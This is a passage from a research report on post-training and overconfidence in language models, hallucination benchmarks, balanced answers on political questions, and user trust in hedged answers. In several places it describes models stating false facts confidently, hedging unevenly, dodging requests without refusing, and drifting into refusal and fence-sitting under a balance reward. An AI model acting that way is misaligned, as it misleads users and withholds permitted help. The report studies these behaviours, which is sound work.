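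### Which stage of training raises confidence

The developers of Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B, released a copy after each stage of post-training, and Huang and colleagues tested all of them:

| Stage | Confident errors | Confident answers, as a share of all questions | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 7% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 14% | 8% |
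| DPO | 621 | 24% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 852 | 28% | 13% |

Confident errors quadrupled with supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences or rewards, so raters' dislike of doubt can't fully explain the increase. Fine-tuning raises the probability of every word in the example answers, whether or not the model knows the fact. Confident errors more than doubled again with DPO and rose another 37% with reinforcement learning. The model's internal confidence in wrong answers rose in this last stage even though a reward for correct answers gives a model no reason to drop "I think".

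In another series, built on Mistral-7B, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning and then rose to 655 after DPO. The fall was mostly due to answer length. The fine-tuned model answered in full sentences, and ordinary variation in wording ("The official…") pulled its average probability below the 0.95 threshold. With the threshold at 0.80, it made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341).

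The way DPO works could explain some of the rise. For each pair of answers, training reduces the quantity

$$-\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

where $m$ is the margin, the difference between the implied rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. The quantity shrinks as $m$ grows, and it has no minimum. If many raters judged the same pair and split 70 to 30, the best margin would be finite, at about 0.85. But a pair with only one rating looks unanimous, so training keeps widening the margin, with less and less force.

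Huang and colleagues propose a ceiling on the margin. Once $m$ reaches it, widening the gap further earns nothing:

$$m_{\text{capped}} = \min\big(m,\; 3.8\, e^{-H/\ln V}\big)$$

$H$ is the entropy of the reference model's predictions, which measures how spread out they are, and $V$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. If the reference model is certain, the ceiling is 3.8, where the Bradley-Terry formula already gives the preferred answer a 98% chance of winning. If its predictions are as spread out as possible, the ceiling falls to 1.4, which gives the preferred answer an 80% chance.

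The ceiling's benefit depends heavily on how long training lasts. After one pass through the preference data, an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B made 1,591 confident errors with the ceiling and 1,630 without it, a 2.4% reduction. After eight passes, it made 1,559 with the ceiling and 2,409 without it, a 35.3% reduction. The model had made 1,615 confident errors before this training, so the ceiling mainly prevented new errors and left most of the existing ones in place.

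### How far the result goes

The models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial systems. A program marked the answers by matching them against lists of accepted names, so it could mark a correct answer wrong. This problem seems minor, since two people checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 98.6% were false.

A bigger concern is that accuracy fell in all five pairs after tuning, so some of the new confident errors may only reflect models being wrong more often. However, another table in the same paper shows accuracy on both sets of questions rising after tuning, and the counts for the base models differ between tables. The exact multiples are therefore doubtful, although confident errors increase in every version of the comparison.

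Users don't see token probabilities. The models also had to answer with only a name, which left no room for hedges like "I think". The study therefore shows that these models had less internal uncertainty, but not how they would have worded it.

Sampling several answers recovers little of the uncertainty lost in post-training. When Huang and colleagues asked the same questions ten more times with some randomness, 68% of the tuned models' confident errors persisted. A measure of agreement between samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models, but only 0.51 for tuned ones. Liu and Cohan used a similar sampling method to estimate confidence, so a model whose hedges perfectly matched such estimates would still state many of these errors without hedging.

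The network still contains some information about whether its confident answers are right. A simple classifier trained on the middle-layer activity of a DPO-trained model separated right from wrong confident answers with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79. Getting the model to use that information is harder. In one test, Huang and colleagues told a tuned model to reply "I do not know" unless it was sure, which removed 5.6% of the confident errors and about a third of the confident correct answers.

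### How often leading models guess

The leading models of late 2026 differ widely in what they do when they don't have the right answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero. Grading answers only as right or wrong encourages models to guess, and the penalty counters this. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that attempting a programming task can be useful even if the attempt may fail, but that a model should never make up a fact.

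The firm also reports what it calls a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines it as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, 4%, at particular reasoning settings. At the high end, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

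A model can have a high rate even when few of its answers are false. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 67. It therefore answered about 12% of questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%, which gives a rate of about 57% (12 out of 21). A model that answered half the questions correctly and had a rate of 4% would give only two false answers per hundred questions, but it would leave 48 without a full answer.

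Some of these wrong answers may be errors that the model held with high confidence, like those in Huang and colleagues' study, rather than guesses. The rate also measures declining rather than hedging, so a low rate doesn't show how the model words the answers it does give.

Still, differences in knowledge alone can't easily explain a range from 4% to 59%. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, had a rate of 8%, while the two most accurate models had rates above 50%. Rates also change quickly within one company. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the original test, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The October 2026 version of the test has different questions,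 so the later 4% isn't strictly comparable, but new questions are unlikely to account for such a large drop.

The most plausible explanation is that developers can choose, within limits, how readily a model answers when unsure, and have made different choices. The published rates don't show which part of training caused the difference, or whether instructions outside training contributed.

Public rankings now give developers some reason to reduce guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) bases 10% of its overall Intelligence Index on accuracy in AA-Omniscience and 5% on avoiding wrong answers. If the 5% part is 100 minus the hallucination rate, the cautious model in the earlier exam example, with 70 right answers, earns 12 points towards the index, while the guesser, with 76, earns 7.6. On the same assumption, cutting GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate from 59% to 4% without changing its accuracy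 would add just under three points to its index score, compared with its two-point lead over Gemini 4 Carbon in November.

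## Why do post-trained models present both sides of contested questions?

A model that gives the wrong capital without hedging may still answer a question about abortion by listing arguments for and against. Base models can write balanced answers but seldom do so unprompted. Researchers have compared two families of Meta models before and after post-training, and in both, balanced answers became the usual style. One of those families was post-trained without reinforcement learning.

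### Two kinds of pluralism

Suppose 60% of a country's people want cities to limit the height of buildings and 40% don't. A model could argue for limits in about 60% of its answers and against them in the rest, or it could present both cases every time. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls the mixture of one-sided answers distributional pluralism and the two-sided answer Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.

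A model is distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as some chosen population would. It is Overton-pluralistic if it gives all the reasonable answers to a question $x$. Sorensen and colleagues write this set as $W(x)$. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. They call an answer "correct" only if someone can verify it conclusively or the overwhelming majority of people would accept it. Balance is a weaker requirement than Overton pluralism, since a balanced answer needs more than one side but not every reasonable one.

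Someone who asks a distributionally pluralistic model a question once will get one side, with no sign that asking again might produce the other. That suits a researcher simulating an opinion poll, but not a voter looking for an overview.

### From "yes" or "no" to "both"

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) put 434 short yes-or-no questions on controversial subjects to versions of Llama 2 7B. They sampled five answers per question from each version and had GPT-4 sort them into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers were "yes" or "no" and relatively few were "both", whereas most of the chat model's answers were "both".

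The chat model also changed its stance less from one sample to the next. The researchers measured this with entropy,

$$H = -\sum_s p_s \log_2 p_s$$

where $p_s$ is the share of the five answers that take stance $s$. Five answers of "both" give an entropy of 0, while three of "yes" and two of "no" give 0.97. The chat model's entropies were lower. Variety between answers therefore fell while variety within each answer rose. (Lake and colleagues call this a move away from distributional pluralism, which is slightly loose, because they measured variation between samples and not a match with any population's opinions.)

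Answer length may explain some of the change. The chat model's answers were about eleven times as long as the base model's, and a one-line answer has little room to present both sides.

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) cites this result as evidence that RLHF promotes balance, but supervised fine-tuning could also have caused the change.

### Whether training creates the style or selects it

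Post-training didn't have to teach a model to give balanced answers if the base model can already produce them when prompted. Lake and colleagues gave the base model instructions and three example conversations, without changing its weights. Its answers became more consistent in stance, and GPT-4's average rating of their helpfulness rose from 2.21 to 4.00 out of 5, compared with 4.78 for the chat model.

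They then tried to make the base model imitate the chat model. They gave it the chat model's answers to similar questions as examples, along with a summary of the answer it was trying to reproduce. To compare two answers, they divided the number of word stems found in both by the number found in either. The best of five imitations scored 0.31 on average against a real chat answer, compared with 0.36 for two chat answers to the same question.

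This test favors the base model, because the summary reveals much of the content, quite possibly including the fact that the answer covers both sides, and because the researchers compared the best of five imitations with an average for the chat model. The result shows that a base model can write in this style when a prompt leads it to, but the stance counts suggest that it usually wouldn't otherwise.

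So the ability to set out two sides seems to come from pretraining, and post-training makes it the default. This fits the earlier formula for the best possible RLHF solution, which implies that training can make a rare style common but can't create one that the reference model would never produce.

Disagreement among raters could be enough to make balanced answers earn a higher reward. Suppose half the raters would answer a question with "yes" and half with "no", and each rater values an answer on their own side at 2 points, a balanced answer at 1 and an answer on the other side at −2. Although no rater likes the balanced answer best, under the Bradley-Terry formula it beats "yes" 27% of the time among the "yes" raters and 95% of the time among the "no" raters, or 61% overall. By symmetry, it also beats "no" 61% of the time. A reward model fitted to all these choices together would score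 balanced answers about 0.45 points higher than either one-sided answer. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that gap would raise the share of balanced answers from 10% to about 91%.

Sorensen and colleagues suggested that RLHF may steer models towards presenting the range of reasonable answers (Overton pluralism) to the extent that users prefer this, and called for further study. Nobody has shown that this happened to Llama 2. Developers can also produce the same effect more directly by writing balanced example answers for supervised fine-tuning.

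### Balance without reinforcement learning

Llama 3.1 shows that a model can learn to present both sides without reinforcement learning. Meta post-trained it with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and rejection sampling (sampling several answers and keeping the best as new training examples). *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the eight-billion-parameter base model with Instruct, the post-trained version, on 84 unfinished sentences about politics, history, science and everyday life.

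The base model completed "Abortion access in America should be..." with "a right, not a privilege", followed by a complaint that most counties had no provider. Instruct's completion called abortion access "a complex and sensitive topic" and began listing arguments for and against. The base model's completions didn't always lean left. One said that Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public health insurance in the US, would "be a disaster for the American people", while Instruct's completion described the proposal. The two models gave similar advice on how to cook a steak.

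Using unfinished sentences as prompts probably exaggerates the contrast between the base and instruct models. A base model continues a text in whatever voice is likely to follow, and a sentence beginning "The ACLU fights for..." could easily come from the website of the ACLU, an American civil liberties group. The base model continued it using "we", while the instruct model treated the same words as a request for information.

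Tam also looked inside the models. In earlier work, Tam had run 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through Instruct and fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity. The classifier yields a direction $\hat\omega$, and the score of any text is

$$s = h \cdot \hat\omega$$

where $h$ is a list of 4,096 numbers describing the model's state at layer 18 of 32. Republican tweets tend to score higher than Democratic ones, and the classifier separated the two with an AUROC of 0.935. On the 84 unfinished sentences, the scores were:

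| | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The range of scores narrowed more than fourfold, but it depends on only the two most extreme sentences. The standard deviation, which uses every sentence, fell a little over threefold. Because the direction comes from Instruct, Tam warns against reading the base model's scores as Republican or Democratic. The narrowing shows that the base model's internal states varied more along this direction, not that the model was four times as partisan.

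The partisan direction remains after post-training. Tam found in earlier work that pushing Instruct's internal state along it as the model wrote could reverse the stance of the text. In the newer study, Tam pushed both models along narrower directions, such as one associated with attacks on Joe Biden. The base model then called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while Instruct kept describing them neutrally.

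Tam concludes that training severed the link between partisan content inside the model and what the model writes, but training may only have weakened it. A push along the full direction could change Instruct's stance, and it moved the score far more than equal narrow pushes did (12.00 against 1.46 in the Biden case). Tam suspects that a long conversation with an obviously partisan user could have a similar effect, but didn't test this.

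Both studies used small versions of their models, Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3.1 (2024). The leading models of 2026 are far more capable, and most of their base versions are private, so evidence about them comes mainly from developers' stated rules and from tests of finished models.

### What developers and the US government ask for

Anthropic has trained its models on traits related to political balance since early 2024. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to discuss subjects such as abortion and gun control without offering an opinion. The company also wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, in terms their supporters would recognise.

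Its main test measures that last ability more than balance within an answer. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with the two requests in each pair coming from opposing political sides, and checks whether the model helps both equally well. Two equally good one-sided essays would pass, which explains how Claude Opus 4.1 could score 95% for even-handedness but only 46% for acknowledging opposing perspectives. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. These models are from 2025, and an Anthropic model did the grading, although GPT-5 agreed with its even-handedness judgements 92% of the time.

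OpenAI's Model Spec likewise makes balance the default and lets users override it. If someone asks for an argument that cities should cap buildings at three storeys, OpenAI wants the model to write one without objecting. In the spec's example of a user who insists that the model pick a side in a debate, the model flips an imaginary coin. Businesses that build on the model can also set a political point of view for it, and Anthropic gives its business customers similar freedom. A user may therefore get one-sided answers from an assistant built on a model that is balanced by default.

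President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers only the models that federal agencies buy. It requires "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Neutrality means that developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. The order requires models to hedge factual claims, by acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, but it doesn't require them to present both sides.

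The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) put this into practice in December 2025 with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. New contracts must include the two principles, and agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies that want more evidence can ask for bias test results, including results from pairs of political prompts. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026) objects that it lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies little scrutiny to existing contracts.

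The order came too late to explain the balance in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 or Anthropic's early traits. It may have made companies more eager to advertise their neutrality. Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's test results in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI".

### Avoiding a verdict and hedging unevenly

A model can sound neutral without being balanced. Fisher and colleagues distinguish presenting all reasonable views from refusing to answer and from avoidance, which means saying something related that doesn't address the question. Their example is a question about what share of the budget should go to schools. The avoidant answer below is theirs, and the others are illustrations:

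| | What share of the budget should go to schools? |
|---|---|
| Balanced | Some want a bigger share, to pay teachers more. Others would put health care first or cut taxes. |
| Refusal | I can't discuss that. |
| Avoidance | K-12 education serves students between the ages of 5 and 18. |
| Unevenly hedged | A bigger share would help pupils. Critics claim that some of it might possibly go to waste. |

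The unevenly hedged answer mentions both sides but favours one, because it states one claim plainly and hedges the other. The other answers avoid taking a side, but only the balanced one explains what the disagreement is about.

Leading models rarely refuse outright. In Anthropic's test, refusals ranged from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. OpenAI rules out refusing a topic merely because it is controversial, and calls such a refusal "itself a form of agenda". Responses that avoid the request without refusing it are harder to detect. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5, used as a grader, sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request.

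*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim et al., 2026) looked for uneven hedging and similar habits by giving models the same request about paired subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. GPT-5.5 produced a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique with more qualifications. Neither answer looks especially biased alone, and a user who asks only one of the questions can't see the difference.

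An AI judge compared the wording of the two answers in each pair, using a list of 38 techniques such as selective caveats. It also rated how helpful each answer was. Higher scores are better on both measures:

| Model | Even wording | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
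| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |

These scores look much worse than Anthropic's, but the two tests measure different things. A model can help both sides equally well and still word its caveats differently. Anthropic also notes that adding criteria makes any model less likely to pass.

Consistency training also suggests how excessive caution can arise. Phan and colleagues found that a reward for even wording alone pushes a model towards hedging, refusing and giving both sides of everything, since an answer that commits to nothing is easy to make symmetrical. A reward for helpfulness alone pushes it to adopt whatever slant the request has. They therefore trained on both, and on the prompts about even wording they multiplied the reward for balance by a separate score for helpfulness. A fence-sitting answer then earns little however even it is. (The trained model's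 lead over the commercial ones is partly a home advantage, because the training reward used the same list of techniques as the test. The researchers did use a different AI judge for the test.)

A model's neutral passages may not always fall at the same point between the two sides. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to write about 14 topics in 16 languages. On each topic in each language, each model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. The researchers trained a small classifier to separate the "for" passages from the "against" passages, then used it to place the neutral ones between them.

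The neutral point moved with the language of the prompt, so a Greek speaker and a Thai speaker could get "neutral" accounts of the same issue that sit closer to different sides. No language leaned the same way on every topic. The effect is modest. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, topic for 26% and the choice of model for 12%, but systematic variation was only 12% of the total. The rest came from differences between prompts within each combination of language, topic and model. The researchers also had only one translation of each phrase, so they can't fully separate the effect of a language from the effect of particular words.

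Amayuelas and colleagues also had the "for" and "against" passages compared by an AI judge, which rated 14.5% of the pairs uneven. The uneven pairs clustered around gender, immigration and climate change, and favoured the same side in all 11 models. Two other judges found fewer uneven pairs, but on the same topics.

### When the evidence is lopsided

A model is sometimes right to treat two sides unevenly. If one side of an argument about climate change relies on false claims, treating both sides alike would mislead readers. Journalists call this false balance, and critics of balanced AI call it "bothsidesism". Presenting two views side by side suggests that they have similar support, and a reader who doesn't know the subject can't tell when they don't.

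Researchers who favour balance accept the point. Fisher and colleagues list it among the costs of presenting every reasonable view, and Sorensen and colleagues raise it against their own proposal. One of the questions Lake and colleagues used, whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, shows how easily it can happen. Answering "both" is better than taking one side on a matter of values, but it's a poor answer to that question, and the overall rise in "both" answers doesn't show how much came from each kind of question.

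Developers reply that they want balance only where a question is open. Anthropic asks for several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", and for factual accuracy on every topic. In OpenAI's example, the right answer to whether tall people should be allowed to play sports is "Yes, of course they should!", and the wrong one begins by calling the question complex. OpenAI also allows a model to explain that a theory has no factual support. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company clarified in August 2026 how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

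This answers the objection in principle, but someone still has to decide which questions are open. The definition of a reasonable answer uses two tests, evidence and popularity, which can conflict. If enough people believe that dinosaurs travelled on the ark, that answer falls within the Overton window and passes the popularity test, however weak the evidence. OpenAI's rule depends on whether there is a "valid opposing perspective", and people who disagree about a subject often also disagree about whether the opposing view is valid.

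Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model could state how much support or certainty each view has. They add that current models struggle to do this, and the weak link between models' hedges and their errors on factual questions supports this claim. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a discussion of the document's first version, includes a different proposal, to make models more aware of the distinction between facts and values.

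Many political questions involve both facts and values. Whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, for example, depends partly on how much money the tax would bring in and partly on what people consider fair. A model should answer the revenue question from evidence, hedging where the evidence is thin, and give a balanced answer on fairness. If it presents both sides of the whole question, it treats the revenue estimate as a matter of opinion too.

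## Do hedges make a model seem more or less authoritative?

When a model hedges a factual claim, such as by putting "probably" before a revenue estimate, readers may conclude that it doesn't know much, or that it is honest about what it doesn't know. Studies of human speakers give some support to both. In experiments with chatbots, hedges mostly make people trust an answer less and follow it less often, though the effect is far smaller when people can read the whole answer than when they see only its first few words.

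### Confidence and doubt in human speakers

People tend to believe confident speakers, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, divide it into two parts: speakers show more confidence the more they know, and listeners find confident speakers more persuasive. When both hold, a listener can benefit from a speaker's knowledge without hearing the reasons. The speaker and listener also need to want the same outcome, so a used-car dealer who confidently says a car will last another five years is unlikely to persuade the buyer.

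In the first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to pick a suspect out of nine photos. Each student had a computer-made picture of the suspect that the partner couldn't see, and in most rounds one picture was a good likeness and the other a poor one. The students could talk, and their pay depended on both partners' choices. As the heuristic predicts, students with the good likeness were more confident and tended to persuade their partners. A later experiment, with geometric shapes instead of faces, found similar effects whether the pairs talked face to face or typed messages. So words alone can signal confidence, as they must in most chatbot conversations.

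Treating confident wording as a sign of knowledge helps listeners only if the two usually go together, and in language models that link is weak. Most of their wrong factual answers contain no hedge, so a reader who trusts unhedged wording will accept many mistakes.

Listeners can learn to discount a speaker who is always sure, but it takes some thought. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes an experiment with two witnesses who each got one fact right and one wrong. One witness was confident both times, the other only when she was right. Adults later believed the second witness, but five- and six-year-olds believed the first, as did adults who were doing another mental task at the same time.

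Admitting doubt can also earn a speaker credit for honesty. Jensen had college students read news stories about cancer research, for example on whether lycopene, the red pigment in tomatoes, helps prevent prostate cancer. When the scientists behind a study pointed out its limitations, readers rated both them and the journalists as more trustworthy, according to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. Ratings of their expertise didn't change. (Doubt that comes from experts contradicting each other tends to lower credibility instead.)

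Other work has found drawbacks to hedging as well as benefits. *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which admitting uncertainty made scientists seem more honest but less competent. In the paper's own experiment, 292 people rated ten short posts about scientific findings, each in a certain or an uncertain version written by ChatGPT. For example, the certain version of one post said that a probiotic "significantly enhances" the absorption of amino acids, while the uncertain version said that it "might potentially enhance" it. Participants trusted the uncertain versions less, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and were less willing to share them. The researchers also analysed 2.2 million Twitter posts. When a user's wording was one standard deviation more uncertain than usual for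 that user, the post got about 4% fewer shares, which is a small effect in practice.

The kind of hedge may explain why expressing doubt raised trust in one experiment and lowered it in the other. The cancer stories mentioned specific limitations of the research. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review of health research, calls this discourse-based hedging and gives a small sample as an example. It distinguishes this from lexical hedging, which relies on words such as "might". The posts mostly used lexical hedging. A scientist who points out a small sample shows some command of the method, whereas a reader learns from "might potentially" only that something is doubtful. Neither experiment compared the two kinds. But the hedges researchers have counted in language models are mostly lexical, so if this explanation is right, they should lower trust more often than they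 raise it.

### When the opening words are all people have

The largest effect of hedging comes from Zhou and colleagues' game about obscure capitals, in which 25 participants each judged 106 replies from an imaginary AI agent after seeing only the opening words. When the opening was hedged, participants chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. They relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty ("I'm certain it's…"), and about as often when it was plain ("It's…").

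A missing hedge can signal certainty because people expect speakers to mention their doubts. Someone who isn't sure of a capital will usually add "I think", so a listener assumes that a bare "It's Nouakchott" comes from someone who knows. The game probably strengthened this inference by showing each participant a mix of plain, boosted and hedged openings, which made a missing hedge easy to notice. Real users of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested would have seen less contrast, since those models rarely used hedges or boosters unless prompted to.

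In three further versions, each with 25 new participants, people saw whole answers and got feedback after each of 50 rounds. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer instead earned nothing. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong.

When Marvin used boosters only on right answers and hedges only on wrong ones, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. In the overconfident version, Marvin put boosters on five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds and then stopped. Participants made the right choice 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% in the remaining 30. Unnecessary hedges did not have this lasting effect. When Marvin hedged five right answers early on, participants' accuracy dropped to 66% but then recovered to 98%.

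In the overconfident version, the best strategy was to rely on every boosted answer, because relying on an answer that was right two times in three earned a third of a point on average, and looking it up earned nothing. So the participants don't seem to have been over-reliant, although Zhou and colleagues describe them that way because they relied on 81% of the early boosted answers when only 66% were right.

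The later losses probably came mostly from too little trust. Hedged answers were always wrong, and participants relied on 9% of them. If that rate held in the last 30 rounds, a success rate of 86% means they also looked up about 19% of the boosted answers, which were always right by then. A few confident mistakes had reduced Marvin's authority, and 30 accurate rounds didn't fully restore it. Outside a game, people often never find out about a mistake, so a real model may not lose authority this way.

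Each group had 25 people, so all these percentages are rough. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude people who weren't trying, so ordinary users may learn more slowly.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges in full answers in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. They gave 404 people in the US eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers, including the links, from real Microsoft Copilot answers. The AI got four of the eight questions wrong.

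In two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" in one group and "It's not clear, but it seems like" in the other. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to accuracy.

| | No hedges | "I'm not sure" | "It's not clear" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
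| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Participants' accuracy | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

People who saw "I'm not sure" had less confidence in the AI, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. "It's not clear" moved all three results in the same direction, but not by enough to rule out chance. Accuracy improved mainly on questions the AI got wrong. Even so, people without the AI did best overall, which isn't surprising because half the AI's answers were false.

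The two phrases worked differently, which the averages don't show. People in the "It's not clear" group agreed with 85% of unhedged answers and 71% of hedged ones, a gap of 14 points. In the "I'm not sure" group, the gap was only 6 points (80% against 73%) and could have been due to chance. "It's not clear" seems to have lowered agreement mainly with the answers that contained it, while "I'm not sure" may have made people a little warier of the whole system.

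Participants' explanations fit this. When the researchers asked why the AI sometimes expressed uncertainty, 21% of the "I'm not sure" group mentioned the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the "It's not clear" group. People in the second group more often mentioned conflicting information or the difficulty of the question.

Random hedges could improve participants' accuracy here because the AI was wrong so often. In the "It's not clear" group, participants were less accurate with a hedge than without one on questions the AI got right (83% versus 95%), but more accurate with a hedge on questions it got wrong (48% versus 33%). If people reacted the same way to a system that was right 90% of the time, hedging an answer at random would lower their accuracy on it by about nine points.

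### Hedges in newer experiments

A newer experiment suggests that readers still react in the same direction, though they may have grown more used to chatbots and their hedges since these two studies appeared in 2024. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 68 people to check simple facts, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast, using a model's answer and its step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty ("I am confident in my reasoning"), one expressing doubt ("I am not fully sure about my thinking process") or neither.

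Trust in the information averaged 4.14 out of 5 with the sentence expressing certainty, 3.97 with neither sentence and 3.75 with the sentence expressing doubt. Trust in the system as a whole followed the same order, at 3.95, 3.76 and 3.55. Expressing doubt therefore lowered trust compared with saying nothing about certainty, which matches the older results.

The size of the effect on behaviour depends heavily on what else people can see:

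| What people saw | Followed without a hedge | Followed with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Opening words only (capitals) | About 90% | About 10% |
| Full answer with links (medical questions) | 81% | 73% for "I'm not sure", 71% for "It's not clear" |
| Full answer with reasoning (simple facts) | 91% | 84% |

The three experiments measured slightly different things. In the capitals game, people chose whether to rely on an answer they hadn't seen; in the medical study, they gave their own answer; and in the third, they accepted or rejected the model's answer. Many people could also have answered the Miami question unaided. Still, the gap between 80 points and 7 to 10 points is too large for these differences to explain easily. Wording influences people far more when it is all they have to go on than when they can also judge the content.

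In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) found no significant effect of tone on trust. Each of their 800 participants saw one picture of a social situation, with a model's moral judgement and its reasoning in a hedged, neutral or confident tone. Trust averaged 2.56 out of 7 for the hedged tone and 2.70 for the other two. Agreement with the judgement hardly varied either.

One reason may be that people already have opinions on moral questions. Trust correlated strongly with agreement (0.82), so tone could explain little of the variation in trust. Each person also saw only one explanation, whereas people in the other three experiments could compare hedged and unhedged answers from the same system.

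Tone did affect how critically people read. Participants reported an error in 50% of hedged explanations, 47% of neutral ones and 41% of confident ones. These rates seem to include explanations without errors, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. But the drop was largest for explanations that left out a necessary step, a real error that people missed about 60% of the time.

A confident tone could make people less likely to notice an error even though average trust barely changed. When an explanation was flawed, people who noticed the error rated their trust in the model at 1.99 on average, and people who missed it rated it at 3.12. If missing an error raises trust by that much, a fall of 6.5 percentage points in the share of people who notice would raise average trust by only 0.07, too little for the study to detect.

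### Hedges in live persuasion

Those experiments added hedges to prepared answers. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, instead counted hedges in live conversations. People took a ten-question quiz while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. On each question, the persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 68% of the time with Claude and 60% of the time with a human. Claude's lead was 3 percentage points for right answers and 10 points for wrong ones.

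Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders and used fewer hedges, but the density of hedges in a persuader's messages didn't predict how often people went along with them. The density of maximizers, which are extreme words such as "completely" and "totally", did predict it. DeepSeek v3, the persuader in a second study, showed the same pattern for both hedges and maximizers. It used maximizers even more than Claude but was less persuasive overall, so a confident style isn't sufficient on its own.

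Despite this result, a hedge on a particular claim may still have an effect. The researchers counted words without looking at what they applied to, and a persuader who writes "maybe it's B, but…" is hedging the rival answer. The researchers also didn't vary the wording at random, so maximizers may be common in messages that persuade for other reasons.

The conversations also support the finding that a model loses authority when people recognise its confident errors. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by roughly a point with each question, mainly because people grew more resistant to its wrong answers. If a quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, compliance afterwards dropped from 73% to 61%, with no such drop for human persuaders.

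### Disclaimers and risk warnings

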